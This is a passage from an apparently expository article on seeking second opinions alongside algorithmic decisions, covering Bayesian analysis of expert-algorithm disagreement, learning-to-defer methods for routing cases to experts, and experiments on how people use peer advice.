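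It would also be safer to use decisions that people made before they saw the algorithm's assessment. Once everyone sees the same score, workers may agree because they are all following it. An organisation that inferred consistency from those decisions and trained its next model on them would pass the old model's errors to the new one as if they were expert judgement. Workers made the 2010–2014 decisions without such a score, since the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

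### Errors that every expert shares

A dissenting expert can be found only if at least one expert does not share the error. Suppose 20 doctors have each assessed the same number of women with a certain set of symptoms, all of whom needed urgent care. Nineteen always called these cases non-urgent, and one always called them urgent. A pooled model that estimates only the rate of "urgent" assessments gives a probability of 0.05, so it labels a new patient "not urgent". The dissenting doctor has an influence of +0.048, and each of the others has −0.0025. The selection rule therefore picks the dissenting doctor, and the aligned influence of 0.5 keeps the case out of the set *A*.

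Now suppose she follows the same rule as the others. The predicted probability falls to zero, and so does every influence. The version of the selection rule that can return nobody does so, but the other version must still return an expert, who will confirm the label. Independent models would do no better, because all 20 would predict the same answer.

The result looks the same whether all 20 doctors are right or all 20 are wrong. A physician who learns that no colleague is likely to disagree could easily mistake this fact about her colleagues for evidence about the patient. If she asks one of them anyway, the confirmation may make her more confident in a wrong decision, which might be worse than remaining in doubt.

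De-Arteaga and colleagues hope that second opinions could make decisions fairer, because some experts may be better placed to speak for groups that an algorithm often misjudges. This requires the hospital to have past judgements from such an expert. Their colposcopy experiment left out images on which all the experts agreed, so it could not test what happens when the hospital has no such judgements.

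Recorded outcomes can sometimes expose a shared error. If workers consistently screen in some kind of call and investigators almost never find a problem, the records give the county a reason to look again. The opposite error is much harder to detect, because when every worker screens out a kind of call, nobody investigates, and any harm may never be recorded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest comparing a model of the workers' decisions with a model of the outcomes. If the two differ on calls that workers would confidently screen out, one of them must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, because the outcome model can only extrapolate to those calls.

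To find out, the county would have to investigate some of the calls that everyone would screen out. If it investigated 300 chosen at random and found no child in danger, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such calls involved a child in danger. This would take staff time and put some families through a needless visit. A hospital could do something similar more easily by sending a random sample of unanimous cases to a specialist from elsewhere, preferably one with different training.

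## Whether an expert's disagreement shows the algorithm is wrong

If an expert and an algorithm give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that the algorithm is wrong depends on how accurate each of them is on similar cases.

### Weighing one answer against another

Let *a* be the chance that the algorithm is right and *e* the chance that the expert is right. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the expert is equally accurate whether or not the algorithm is right. They then disagree in two situations. The algorithm is wrong and the expert right with probability (1 − *a*)*e*, and the reverse has probability *a*(1 − *e*). Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

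- P(algorithm wrong | they disagree) = (1 − *a*)*e* / [(1 − *a*)*e* + *a*(1 − *e*)]

The figures below come from applying this formula, and its counterpart for agreement, to an invented expert who is right 80% of the time:

| Algorithm's accuracy | Chance it is wrong before anyone asks | If the expert disagrees | If the expert agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
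| 90% | 10% | 31% | 3% |

When an expert disagrees with an algorithm, the algorithm is more likely wrong than right only if the expert is more accurate. But *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple algorithms often predict better than experts.

A disagreement can matter even when the algorithm is probably right. In the last row, a disagreement triples the chance that the algorithm is wrong. Suppose the label is "don't refer" and the physician considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless referral. She should refer any patient with more than a 20% chance of needing it, so a 31% chance that the label is wrong is enough to change her decision.

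### Correlated errors

Doctors who trained together may misread the same photographs, and a pooled model that learned from their judgements may misread them too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure this tendency by the correlation *ρ* (rho) between two parties' errors. The chance that both are wrong is

- (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) + *ρ* √[*a*(1 − *a*)*e*(1 − *e*)]

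A correlation of 0.3 between the two parties' errors changes the figures in the table. When the 80%-accurate expert disagrees with the 90%-accurate algorithm, the chance that the algorithm is wrong falls from 31% to 23%. For the 70%-accurate algorithm, it rises from 63% to 69%. Each additional shared error removes one case from the errors each party makes alone, which reduces the smaller total by a larger proportion. Disagreement therefore favours the more accurate party even more strongly, and the break-even point is still where the two are equally accurate. Agreement becomes less reassuring, as the chance that the 90%-accurate algorithm is wrong when the expert agrees rises from 3% to 7%.

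Guo and colleagues studied when a person and an AI can do better together than the more accurate of them could alone. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, their accuracy is the average of the two. A rule that considers how confident each is can do better, but only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain threshold. In data on 4,000 human–AI pairs classifying images, combining the answers raised accuracy by 4.2% when the correlation was below the threshold. At or above it, the gain was 0.3%, which could have been chance.

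The same mathematics applies to two people. In Guo and colleagues' example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time. If they share an institution and its habits, their correlation might be 0.8, and no such rule could improve on either of them, but one could if the correlation were 0.4. These numbers are rough because the simple formula for the threshold is exact only for people who do little better than chance.

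A lone dissenter can also be more credible than she looks if the majority's judgments are correlated. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which one person tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements and millions tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says "female" and the millions say "male", an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree. Similarly, if nineteen doctors follow the same guideline and a twentieth uses a different but equally reliable method, the nineteen votes behind the pooled model's label count for little more than one.

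### When the dissent is predictable

Everything so far assumes that the expert could have answered either way. A method that recommends an expert because she will disagree undermines that assumption. Bayes' rule shows why when it is written in terms of odds:

- odds that the algorithm is wrong, after a disagreement = odds before × P(expert disagrees | algorithm wrong) / P(expert disagrees | algorithm right)

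An 80%-accurate expert with independent errors disagrees 80% of the time when the algorithm is wrong and 20% when it is right, so her disagreement multiplies the odds that the algorithm is wrong by four. An expert who always says no to a "refer" label would do so whether the algorithm was right or wrong, so her disagreement would leave the odds unchanged. Barnett gives the example of a student who always writes the opposite of his neighbour's answer, so that anybody who has seen the neighbour's paper learns nothing from the student's.

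Choosing an expert because she disagrees causes the same problem even if no individual expert is perfectly predictable. Barnett and Li's *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* describes a mathematics test taken by a million equally able students, each of whom gets 90% of such questions right. One student asks the teacher whether anybody gave a different answer to question 17, and the teacher lists 100 who did. She has no reason to worry, since about 100,000 others would probably have got the question wrong even if she got it right. But if she had asked only the student in the next seat, and that student had disagreed, she would have had good reason to doubt her answer.

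Barnett and Li propose that a sample of opinions is good evidence only if the method of choosing it makes a particular answer about as likely as it would be from an arbitrary peer. A search for a dissenter deliberately breaks this rule. In a hypothetical hospital, 20 doctors and an algorithm are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If a physician asks one doctor at random and he disagrees with the algorithm, the chance that the algorithm is wrong rises from 10% to 50%. If she instead uses a perfect method for finding a dissenter and finds one, the chance rises only to 11%, because even when the algorithm is right, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 doctors would contradict it.

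### What a predicted dissenter can still add

A physician's colleague can give reasons for her opinion, and a forecast of whether she will disagree with the algorithm does not reveal them. Suppose the algorithm has a 20% chance of being wrong and the colleague is certain to contradict it. In half the cases where the algorithm is wrong, but only a tenth of those where it is right, she can point to something in the photograph that the physician overlooked and can then check. If she does so, the chance that the algorithm is wrong rises to 56%. If she has nothing to point to, it falls to 12%, even though she still disagrees.

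This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on the quality of the reasons and on the physician's ability to tell good ones from bad. If a doctor can argue equally well against right and wrong labels, her reasons give the physician no more information than her vote does. Guo and colleagues' limits apply only to combining answers that people have already given, so they do not cover discussions that produce new ones.

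Real forecasts are also uncertain. In the colposcopy test, the expert chosen by the influence method contradicted the label on 72% of the contested images, so a physician could not have been sure of the answer. But an unpredictable answer is not necessarily informative. An expert's disagreement is evidence against the algorithm only if the expert is more likely to disagree when the algorithm is wrong. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die, copies his neighbour's answer on any number from one to five and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict the student's answer for certain, but we learn from it only how the die fell.

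Two invented doctors illustrate the difference. Each contradicts the algorithm on 72% of a certain kind of case, and the algorithm is wrong on 40% of them:

| | Disagrees when the algorithm is wrong | Disagrees when it is right | Chance it is wrong if she disagrees | Chance it is wrong if she agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 72% | 72% | 40% | 40% |
| Second doctor | 90% | 60% | 50% | 14% |

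The first doctor's answer is useless, and the second doctor's is useful mainly when she agrees with the algorithm, since her agreement changes the chance of an error by 26 percentage points and her disagreement by only 10. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied a model by Calvert to foreign policy and similarly argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. A physician who consults a doctor likely to disagree with the algorithm should therefore give particular weight to that doctor's agreement.

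Another reply is that the forecast is itself evidence. Barnett and Li imagine a tyrant who foresees which people would come to believe a certain claim and kills all 1,000 of them. The 1,000 survivors all reject the claim, but they should still doubt their view because they know that just as many people would have disagreed. By the same reasoning, a physician who learns that a competent colleague would object to the label has some reason to doubt it before she has spoken to anyone.

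However, the survivors know how many people were on each side. A physician who hears only about the likely dissenter is like the student with the teacher's list. In the earlier example, doctors A, B and C had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 of referring the patient. C's likely objection is fair evidence only when considered with A's and B's likely support, and the pooled probability of 0.6 already combines all three. This reply is a good argument for showing the physician every doctor's forecast, but not for calling C.

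### Information that only the expert has

An expert's dissent would be much more valuable if she knew something about the patient that the model did not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether experts make good use of such information. Let *X* be the recorded features of a case, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing to the record, then among cases with the same *X*, her predictions are unrelated to the outcomes:

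- *Y* ⟂ *Ŷ* | *X*

where ⟂ means "is independent of". The test pairs cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly so. It then repeatedly swaps the expert's two predictions within randomly chosen pairs and counts how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert was probably using something outside the record.

Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and haemoglobin. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. The physicians were evidently distinguishing between patients who would get the same score. For example, they may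 have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, so even an expert who is less accurate overall can have useful information that the algorithm lacks. The result applies only to those nine characteristics, and a model with fuller records might capture some of what the physicians knew. The test also does not account for the possibility that admitting a patient changes the outcome.

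Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for cases that people can distinguish but an algorithm cannot. They found that human judgement could improve predictions on particular cases identifiable in advance, even though the algorithms often did better on average. A hospital could use this approach to seek second opinions on the kinds of cases where a doctor's judgement has improved predictions in the past, whether or not she is likely to disagree with the algorithm.

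A predicted dissent is harder to defend in this way. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues observe that recorded data cannot predict a decision with near certainty if the decision partly depends on unrecorded information. They use this to show that unrecorded information does not invalidate their method for finding consistent decisions, but the point also applies to dissent. If the records correctly give a doctor a 95% chance of contradicting the label, she sides with the label in only 5% of such cases, so whatever she learns from talking to patients seldom changes her answer. The more confidently a method can predict her dissent, the less likely her dissent is to reflect something the records leave out.

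When the forecast is 70%, unrecorded information could more easily explain the doctor's disagreement, but she may simply be inconsistent. Alur, Laine and colleagues' test could help to distinguish these explanations if a hospital applied it to patients with the same recorded features whom she had judged differently. The hospital would need a great many of her cases, since only 44 of the 1,000 pairs in the emergency study gave any information.

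An expert whose disagreement is highly predictable may still be right because she understands the recorded facts better than her colleagues do. She might have learned that a faint pattern in the photograph matters, while the pooled model learned mostly from doctors who ignore it. We would then need her record on past patients, not just her disagreement, to see her skill.

### A limit on the dissenter's accuracy

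Past cases can also show a limit on how accurate a dissenting expert could be, even if nobody knows which of her answers were right. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) studies which levels of accuracy are logically possible given how often several parties agree. The bound below is a simple derivation for one expert and one algorithm that doesn't assume their errors are independent.

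Suppose the algorithm is right in a share *a* of a certain kind of case, and the expert agrees with it in a share *g*. Her right answers fall into two groups:

- Cases where the algorithm is also right. The two must then agree, so these make up at most *g* of the total.
- Cases where the algorithm is wrong. These make up at most 1 − *a*.

Her accuracy is therefore at most *g* + 1 − *a*, or 1 − (*a* − *g*). If *g* exceeds *a*, she must share some of the algorithm's errors, and for a yes-or-no question the limit is 1 − (*g* − *a*). Either way, her accuracy is at most one minus the gap between the algorithm's accuracy and her rate of agreement with it.

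If the algorithm is right in 60% of such cases and the expert contradicts it in 90%, she can be right in at most 50%, made up of the 10% where she agrees with it and the 40% where it is wrong. When she disagrees with the algorithm, she can be right only if it is wrong, so at most 40 ÷ 90, or 44%, of her disagreements can be right.

An expert who contradicts the algorithm in 90% of cases can be more accurate than it only if the algorithm is right less than 55% of the time. If the expert contradicts it in 72% of cases, the algorithm must be right less than 64% of the time. An algorithm that is 90% accurate overall may still be that inaccurate for some groups, such as patients with a rare condition. A hospital would have to measure the algorithm's accuracy on those patients separately before treating an expert's predicted disagreement as a warning that the algorithm may be wrong.

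### Questions with no single right answer

Bayes' rule and the accuracy bound both assume that one answer is correct. Many professional judgements have no independent answer to check against, and researchers treat the majority view as the truth. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates how this affects accuracy scores. If three in five doctors typically give the majority answer, a typical doctor's expected accuracy is 60%. On 100 such cases, that doctor would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of scoring 80%. An algorithm that has learned to predict the majority could easily outscore every doctor without knowing anything about the patients that the doctors don't. A doctor who disagrees with the majority is marked wrong by definition, so her score does not measure her skill.

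People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what to do. Suppose two doctors both think that a patient has a 30% chance of disease. One considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless referral, and so refers anyone with a chance above 20%. The other considers it one and a half times as bad, which puts the cut-off at 40%. The first will advise the physician to refer the patient and the second will advise against it, although neither has misread the photograph.

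When physicians and an algorithm apply different standards, the physicians' decisions can look like mistakes. The emergency physicians in Alur, Laine and colleagues' study admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of all patients went on to have an outcome that justified admission, such as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding. By that measure, the physicians were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to stay, compared with about 1% for the physicians. Simple accuracy counts a needless admission as equal to a missed emergency, which few physicians would accept. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, a rule closer to the physicians' own standard, was right 60% of the time and missed 2% of the patients who needed to stay. Most of the apparent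 gap in accuracy between the physicians and the score therefore came from the choice of standard.

When a disagreement is about standards, it matters much less that the dissent was predictable. A doctor who always favours caution still represents a view that the patient may share and that the pooled model's label may have hidden. But her dissent does not show that the algorithm made an error, and asking more doctors would only show how popular each standard is. Someone with the authority to choose between the standards, perhaps the patient, has to do so.

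The physician can often tell which kind of disagreement this is by asking her colleague how likely the disease is and how likely it would have to be to justify a referral. If the colleague's estimate differs from the model's, one of the estimates may be wrong. If only the cut-off for referral differs, the disagreement is about what risk is acceptable. Many of the dissenters in De-Arteaga and colleagues' colposcopy experiment may have differed from the model only in their cut-off for an acceptable image.

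## Choosing the expert most likely to be right

An expert's past judgements show how often she would contradict the algorithm. If a hospital also knows which patients turned out to need a specialist, it can work out how often she was right. Learning to defer uses these outcomes to train a system that either answers each case itself or hands it to an expert. The system is meant to choose the expert most likely to be right, whether or not she would disagree with the algorithm.

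### The rule of least expected cost

For each case, the system takes one action from a short list: the model answers, or expert *h*₁ does, or *h*₂ does, and so on. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, attach a cost to each action. A common choice, where *y* is the correct answer, is

- for the model: 1 if *d̂*(*x*) differs from *y*, and 0 otherwise
- for expert *h*ᵢ: 1 if *d*ᵢ(*x*) differs from *y*, and 0 otherwise, plus *β*ᵢ

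where *β*ᵢ (beta) is the price of consulting her, measured in errors. Nobody knows *y* in advance, so the system compares expected costs. If *α*₀(*x*) is the chance that the model is right about cases like *x*, and *α*ᵢ(*x*) is the chance that expert *h*ᵢ is, these are

- for the model: 1 − *α*₀(*x*)
- for expert *h*ᵢ: 1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*) + *β*ᵢ

and the system takes the action with the lowest.

The expert most likely to dissent and the expert most likely to be right can be different people. Doctors A, B and C, from the earlier invented example, refer 90%, 70% and 20% of a certain kind of patient. Suppose all three judged the same 100 patients of this kind, and follow-up showed that 60 needed a specialist. The pooled model, which uses only the photograph, labels all 100 "refer" and is right in 60 cases.

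| Doctor | Referred, of the 60 who needed it | Referred, of the 40 who did not | Contradicts the label | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 35 | 10% | 60% |
| B | 56 | 14 | 30% | 82% |
| C | 18 | 2 | 80% | 56% |

A physician looking for someone to disagree with the model would ask C, but learning to defer selects B. Before any consultation charge, B's expected cost is 0.18, compared with 0.40 for the model and 0.44 for C.

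An expert can improve on the model only by contradicting it, so disagreement still matters. B contradicts it on 30 patients and is right on 26 of them, a net gain of 22 correct answers. C contradicts it on 80 and is right on 38, a net loss of 4. B is therefore worth consulting if taking up her time is considered less bad than making 0.22 errors per patient. If it is considered worse, the system would let the model answer, so the same rule determines both whether to consult an expert and which one.

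### Surrogate losses

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters by following the slope of a loss. The number of errors has no useful slope, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no decisions, and when the count does change, it jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the number of errors.

The most common surrogate treats the experts as extra labels. With three doctors, the system scores five options: "refer", "don't refer", "ask A", "ask B" and "ask C". It converts the scores into shares, *q*, that add up to 1. The loss for a training case is

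- −log *q*(correct label) − Σ log *q*(ask *h*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the experts who were right about that case. Minimising it raises the share of the correct label and of every expert who was right. For a new case, the system takes the option with the largest share.

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to good decisions. Bayes-consistency guarantees that it does when the system can represent any rule. A second guarantee, realizable consistency, applies to a limited family of rules, such as those a particular network can represent. If some rule in the family makes no errors, minimising the surrogate finds such a rule. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier surrogates for several experts had only the first guarantee. They constructed a family of surrogates with the second and proved that one of them has both. The second guarantee is of limited use to a hospital, where no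 rule is likely to be free of errors.

One-stage training fits the model together with the router, which decides who answers. Two-stage training adds an existing model to the list of experts and fits only the router, so it suits a hospital that already uses a tool. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, compared the two on small pictures of clothing with artificial specialists. Accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points when the model and the router were separate networks. Letting them share part of a network, which requires training them together, raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%.

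### The data each method needs

Learning to defer requires the correct answer to every training case. Standard training also requires every expert's answer to every case, so *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes querying only some of the experts on each one. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), Cortes, Mao and colleagues trained a router on 4,000 questions. Collecting every expert's answers was easy because the experts were language models, but a hospital with six doctors would need 24,000 readings for the same number of cases. The influence method of De-Arteaga and colleagues can use records in which each patient saw one doctor, and it doesn't require outcomes.

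The influence method and independent models can be used without ground truth, but learning to defer requires it. Nobody could have trained a deferral system on the colposcopy ratings, for example. A hospital could treat the majority's view as the correct answer, but the system would then learn to send cases to whichever doctor agrees most with her colleagues.

Selective labels can be worse than no outcome data. If the hospital learns the true diagnosis only when a doctor refers the patient, it can count each doctor's needless referrals but not the cases she missed. Of C's 20 referrals, 18 (90%) were right, compared with 80% for B and 61% for A. C therefore looks like the best doctor on these records, although she missed 42 of the 60 patients who needed a specialist.

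### Why adding experts can make the system worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that systems trained with the standard surrogates make more errors as experts are added, even though an extra expert should never hurt, since the system can ignore her. The labels and the experts share a total of 1, so each expert who is often right reduces the labels' share. If *A* is the sum of the experts' accuracies on a case, the ideal share for each label is its true probability divided by 1 + *A*.

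Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.9, the wrong one has 0.1, and every expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert, the two labels' shares are 0.50 and 0.06. With twenty experts, they fall to 0.053 and 0.006. The correct label still has the larger share, which is all that Bayes-consistency guarantees. But when training data are limited, chance can easily reverse such a small gap.

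Liu and colleagues proposed a surrogate called PiCCE, which rewards only one expert per training case: of those who were right, the one the system currently scores highest. They tested it on images with simulated experts on dog breeds, and on two datasets with real human experts, MiceBone and Chaoyang. The table gives the error rates of the whole system, averaged over three runs:

| Data | Number of experts | Standard surrogate | PiCCE |
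|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Dog breeds | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

PiCCE helps, though on Chaoyang its errors also rose as experts joined.

### Losing the specialist

Montreuil and colleagues showed that PiCCE also has a flaw. Suppose a generalist and a specialist in a rare disease are both right about a patient. PiCCE raises the score of whichever doctor already has the higher score and lowers the other's, exactly as if that doctor had been wrong. A generalist who starts with a slightly higher score gains a larger lead with each such patient, and the system may never learn to choose the specialist. In a simulation of this situation, PiCCE selected the specialist with probability 0 on cases that she and other experts all got right.

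Their alternative predicts separately whether each expert will be right, so one expert being right does not lower the estimate for another. It selected the specialist with probability 0.994. It also coped with redundant experts. On an image task with 32 largely interchangeable simulated experts, it was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for PiCCE, 71.2% for the standard surrogate and 90.8% for the model without any experts.

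These models resemble the independent models described earlier, but they predict whether a doctor will be right rather than what she will say. Because each expert has her own term in the loss, a hospital could plausibly leave out the terms for doctors who didn't see a given patient, and so train on records with one doctor per case. It would then have the same problem as before, that different doctors see different patients.

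Montreuil and colleagues also used answers that real people had given about pictures of animals and vehicles. Their system was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% to 96.0% for the other deferral methods and about 89% for the model alone. "Expert 1" could be a different person for each picture, so the result shows the value of asking a human about the right pictures but provides little evidence about choosing between people.

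### When one expert gets nearly every case

A router can also fail by sending almost everything to the expert who is best on average. Cortes and colleagues tested this on mathematics and history questions, with three language models of different sizes as the experts. The largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of the questions, but a standard two-stage router sent it 99.6% of them. Their method, MILD, requires higher confidence before the router chooses an expert it already tends to pick. With MILD, the router sent the largest model 83.3% of the questions.

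The better balance barely changed the number of errors. The average loss fell from 0.438 to 0.425, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across five runs. The difference was clearer when the loss included each model's running costs. The largest model was then the best choice for 31.2% of questions. The standard router never used it, while MILD used it for 17.9% of questions, which cut the average loss from 0.928 to 0.813.

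These losses don't account for the strain on a doctor who receives nearly every request. The influence method's formula doesn't limit anyone's workload either, although the method spread requests fairly evenly in the colposcopy test.

### Putting a price on an expert's time

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, worked out the best assignment when each expert can take only a fixed share of the cases. It has a simple form. Each expert gets a number *λ*ᵢ, called a shadow price, and each case goes to the expert with the highest value of

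- *α*ᵢ(*x*) − *λ*ᵢ

The price is high for an expert whom the system would otherwise overuse. In this invented example, a senior doctor is better than a junior one at everything but has time for only half the cases, and half the cases are severe:

| | Senior doctor is right | Junior doctor is right | Senior's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| Severe cases | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

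With no limit on her caseload, the senior doctor would take every case and be right 90% of the time. Dividing the cases at random would lower accuracy to about 83%. A shadow price of 10 points gives her the severe cases and her colleague the mild ones, for an accuracy of 89%. She gets the cases on which she is least accurate because replacing her on those would lower accuracy the most.

The hospital does not need to know beforehand how much to deduct from each expert's expected accuracy to limit her caseload. Wu and colleagues keep a running count for each expert, which rises when she gets a case and falls by an amount set by her target share whenever a case arrives. They subtract a multiple of this count from her expected accuracy, so she is less likely to get the next case if she has recently had too many. In their tests, which included human annotators, using each case's features to assign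 it did better than assigning cases at random within the same limits. A physician looking for a dissenter could instead subtract a multiple of the count from each doctor's predicted chance of disagreeing.

Setting an expert's long-run share of cases does not prevent a rush on a particular afternoon. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore treats the burden of asking an expert as dependent on the system's current state. A consultation worth having when a doctor is free may not be worth it when twenty patients are already waiting for her.

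### Experts whose availability and skill change

Doctors work shifts, get tired and learn, so the available experts and their accuracy change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps learning as these changes happen. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right, so it has no data on how the other experts would have done.

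An expert who has a few bad results might then never get another case, even if she has since improved. To avoid this, the system sometimes picks an option at random. In the main proof, the chance of a random pick at case *t* is *t*^(−1/3) or one half, whichever is smaller, which gives 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. The options include the labels themselves, so in a hospital some patients would get a randomly chosen diagnosis. Choosing at random among qualified colleagues for a second opinion would be much easier to defend.

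Dang and colleagues measured success by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Under their assumptions, expected regret over *T* cases grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per case halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. They also ran the system on 100,000 news articles in four categories with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed at the others, which is probably a neater division of skills than exists among doctors. Over time, the experts' specialities changed, and experts joined and left. The system's accuracy rose during these changes, and the experts it selected were usually right.

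### Asking an expert without adopting her answer

All of these systems accept the chosen expert's answer as it stands. But a second opinion is advice, which the decision-maker can weigh against what she knows about the adviser. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) brings learning to defer closer to this. Its system asks an expert for an answer, then corrects it using what it has learned from that expert's earlier answers.

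The answers are numbers, such as temperature forecasts. If *M* is the expert's answer and *m* is the model's own prediction, the final prediction is

- *M* + *Δ*(*M* − *m*)

where *Δ* is a correction that depends on how far the expert departs from the model. The system fixes the function *Δ* before it sees the answer. It can remove a constant bias, or shrink the answers of somebody who exaggerates, and it can adjust large disagreements differently from small ones.

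In one of their examples, the true value is either −0.3 or 0.3, with equal chances, and the model always predicts 0, so its squared error is 0.09. The expert's answer is too high by up to 0.3, depending on known conditions. When it is 0.3 too high, her squared error is also 0.09, and a system that had to adopt her answer would have no reason to pay for it. A system that could subtract 0.3 from her answer would be exactly right every time.

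The system has to learn the correction while it is also deciding whom to ask. Its early corrections are poor, which makes a useful expert look useless. If it then stops asking her, it never collects the answers it needs to improve the correction. Response-Aware UCB calculates a limit on how much of an expert's apparent error could be due to an unfinished correction, and favours asking anyone whose corrected answers might still prove good. A new expert starts with a correction learned from everybody's answers and gradually acquires her own, which is another form of partial pooling. The method's regret is how much worse it does in total than an ideal system that already knows the best expert and the best correction each time. Under the paper's assumptions, this regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of cases.

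They compared the method with seven others that adopt answers unchanged, on one artificial data stream and three of weather data. Its total cost, including consultation fees, was the lowest on all four, 1.7% to 7.3% below the best of the others. When they gave two simpler routers the same ability to correct answers, one did equally well on three streams, so most of the benefit seems to come from the correction. They also varied the fee on one weather stream. The method consulted an expert on 96% of cases at the lowest fee and on 0.1% at a fee fifty times higher.

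The experts in these tests were other models or simulated sensors, and the true value was available after every prediction. A hospital may wait months for an outcome or never get one. The method also assumes that asking an expert for an answer doesn't affect the answer. A doctor who learns that the hospital discounts her caution might start to overstate it.

For a yes-or-no question, a correction can turn the doctor's answer into a probability. The figures below come from the earlier table of 100 patients, 60% of whom needed a specialist:

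| Doctor | Chance the patient needs a specialist if she says "refer" | If she says "don't refer" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 13% |
| C | 90% | 53% |

A search for a dissenter would lead to C, but even after C objects, the patient is more likely than not to need a specialist. A physician who would refer anyone with more than a 20% chance of needing one should still refer this patient, and should change her mind only if B objects.

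C can still be the right person to ask. If the next step were a risky operation that the physician would recommend only when at least 85% sure, C would be the only doctor whose answer could justify it. A system that had to adopt her answers would never consult her, because she is right less often than the model. If the system applies a correction instead, the best person to ask depends on which decision that person's answer could change.

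## How decision-makers use a second opinion

A deferral system can learn from hundreds of past answers how much to trust each expert, but a physician who calls a colleague has to judge this herself, often with little idea of how reliable the colleague is on such cases. The argument for recommending a dissenter assumes, as its fourth premise, that she will judge it well.

The most direct evidence comes from *Does More Advice Help?*, in which Lu, Wang and Yin report three randomised experiments with crowdworkers. They registered their main analyses for all three in advance.

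### Second opinions on every case

In the first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, which was right on 15 of the reviews. A control group saw nothing else, while three other groups also saw the verdict of another crowdworker. This second verdict matched the AI's on 77% of the reviews in one group, 51% in another and 30% in the third.

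Second opinions made people follow the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations, all of them statistically significant:

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 51% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. With the peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in under-reliance applied to three times as many reviews. Together, the two changes lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. If both effects stayed the same size, these second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than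 about 66% of the time.

Second opinions had a clearer benefit for people's confidence. People whose peers agreed with the AI least often were more confident than the control group in their correct decisions, but not significantly more confident in their wrong ones. They also spent longer on each review.

### How people reacted to a single dissent

Lu, Wang and Yin also estimated how a peer's dissent on a particular review affected the chance that somebody would follow the AI. Converted from their regression coefficients, the chances for a typical person and review are:

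| Second opinion | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Dissent from a peer who agrees with the AI 77% of the time | 67% | 55% |
| Dissent from a peer who agrees 51% of the time | 72% | 59% |
| Dissent from a peer who agrees 30% of the time | 73% | 49% |

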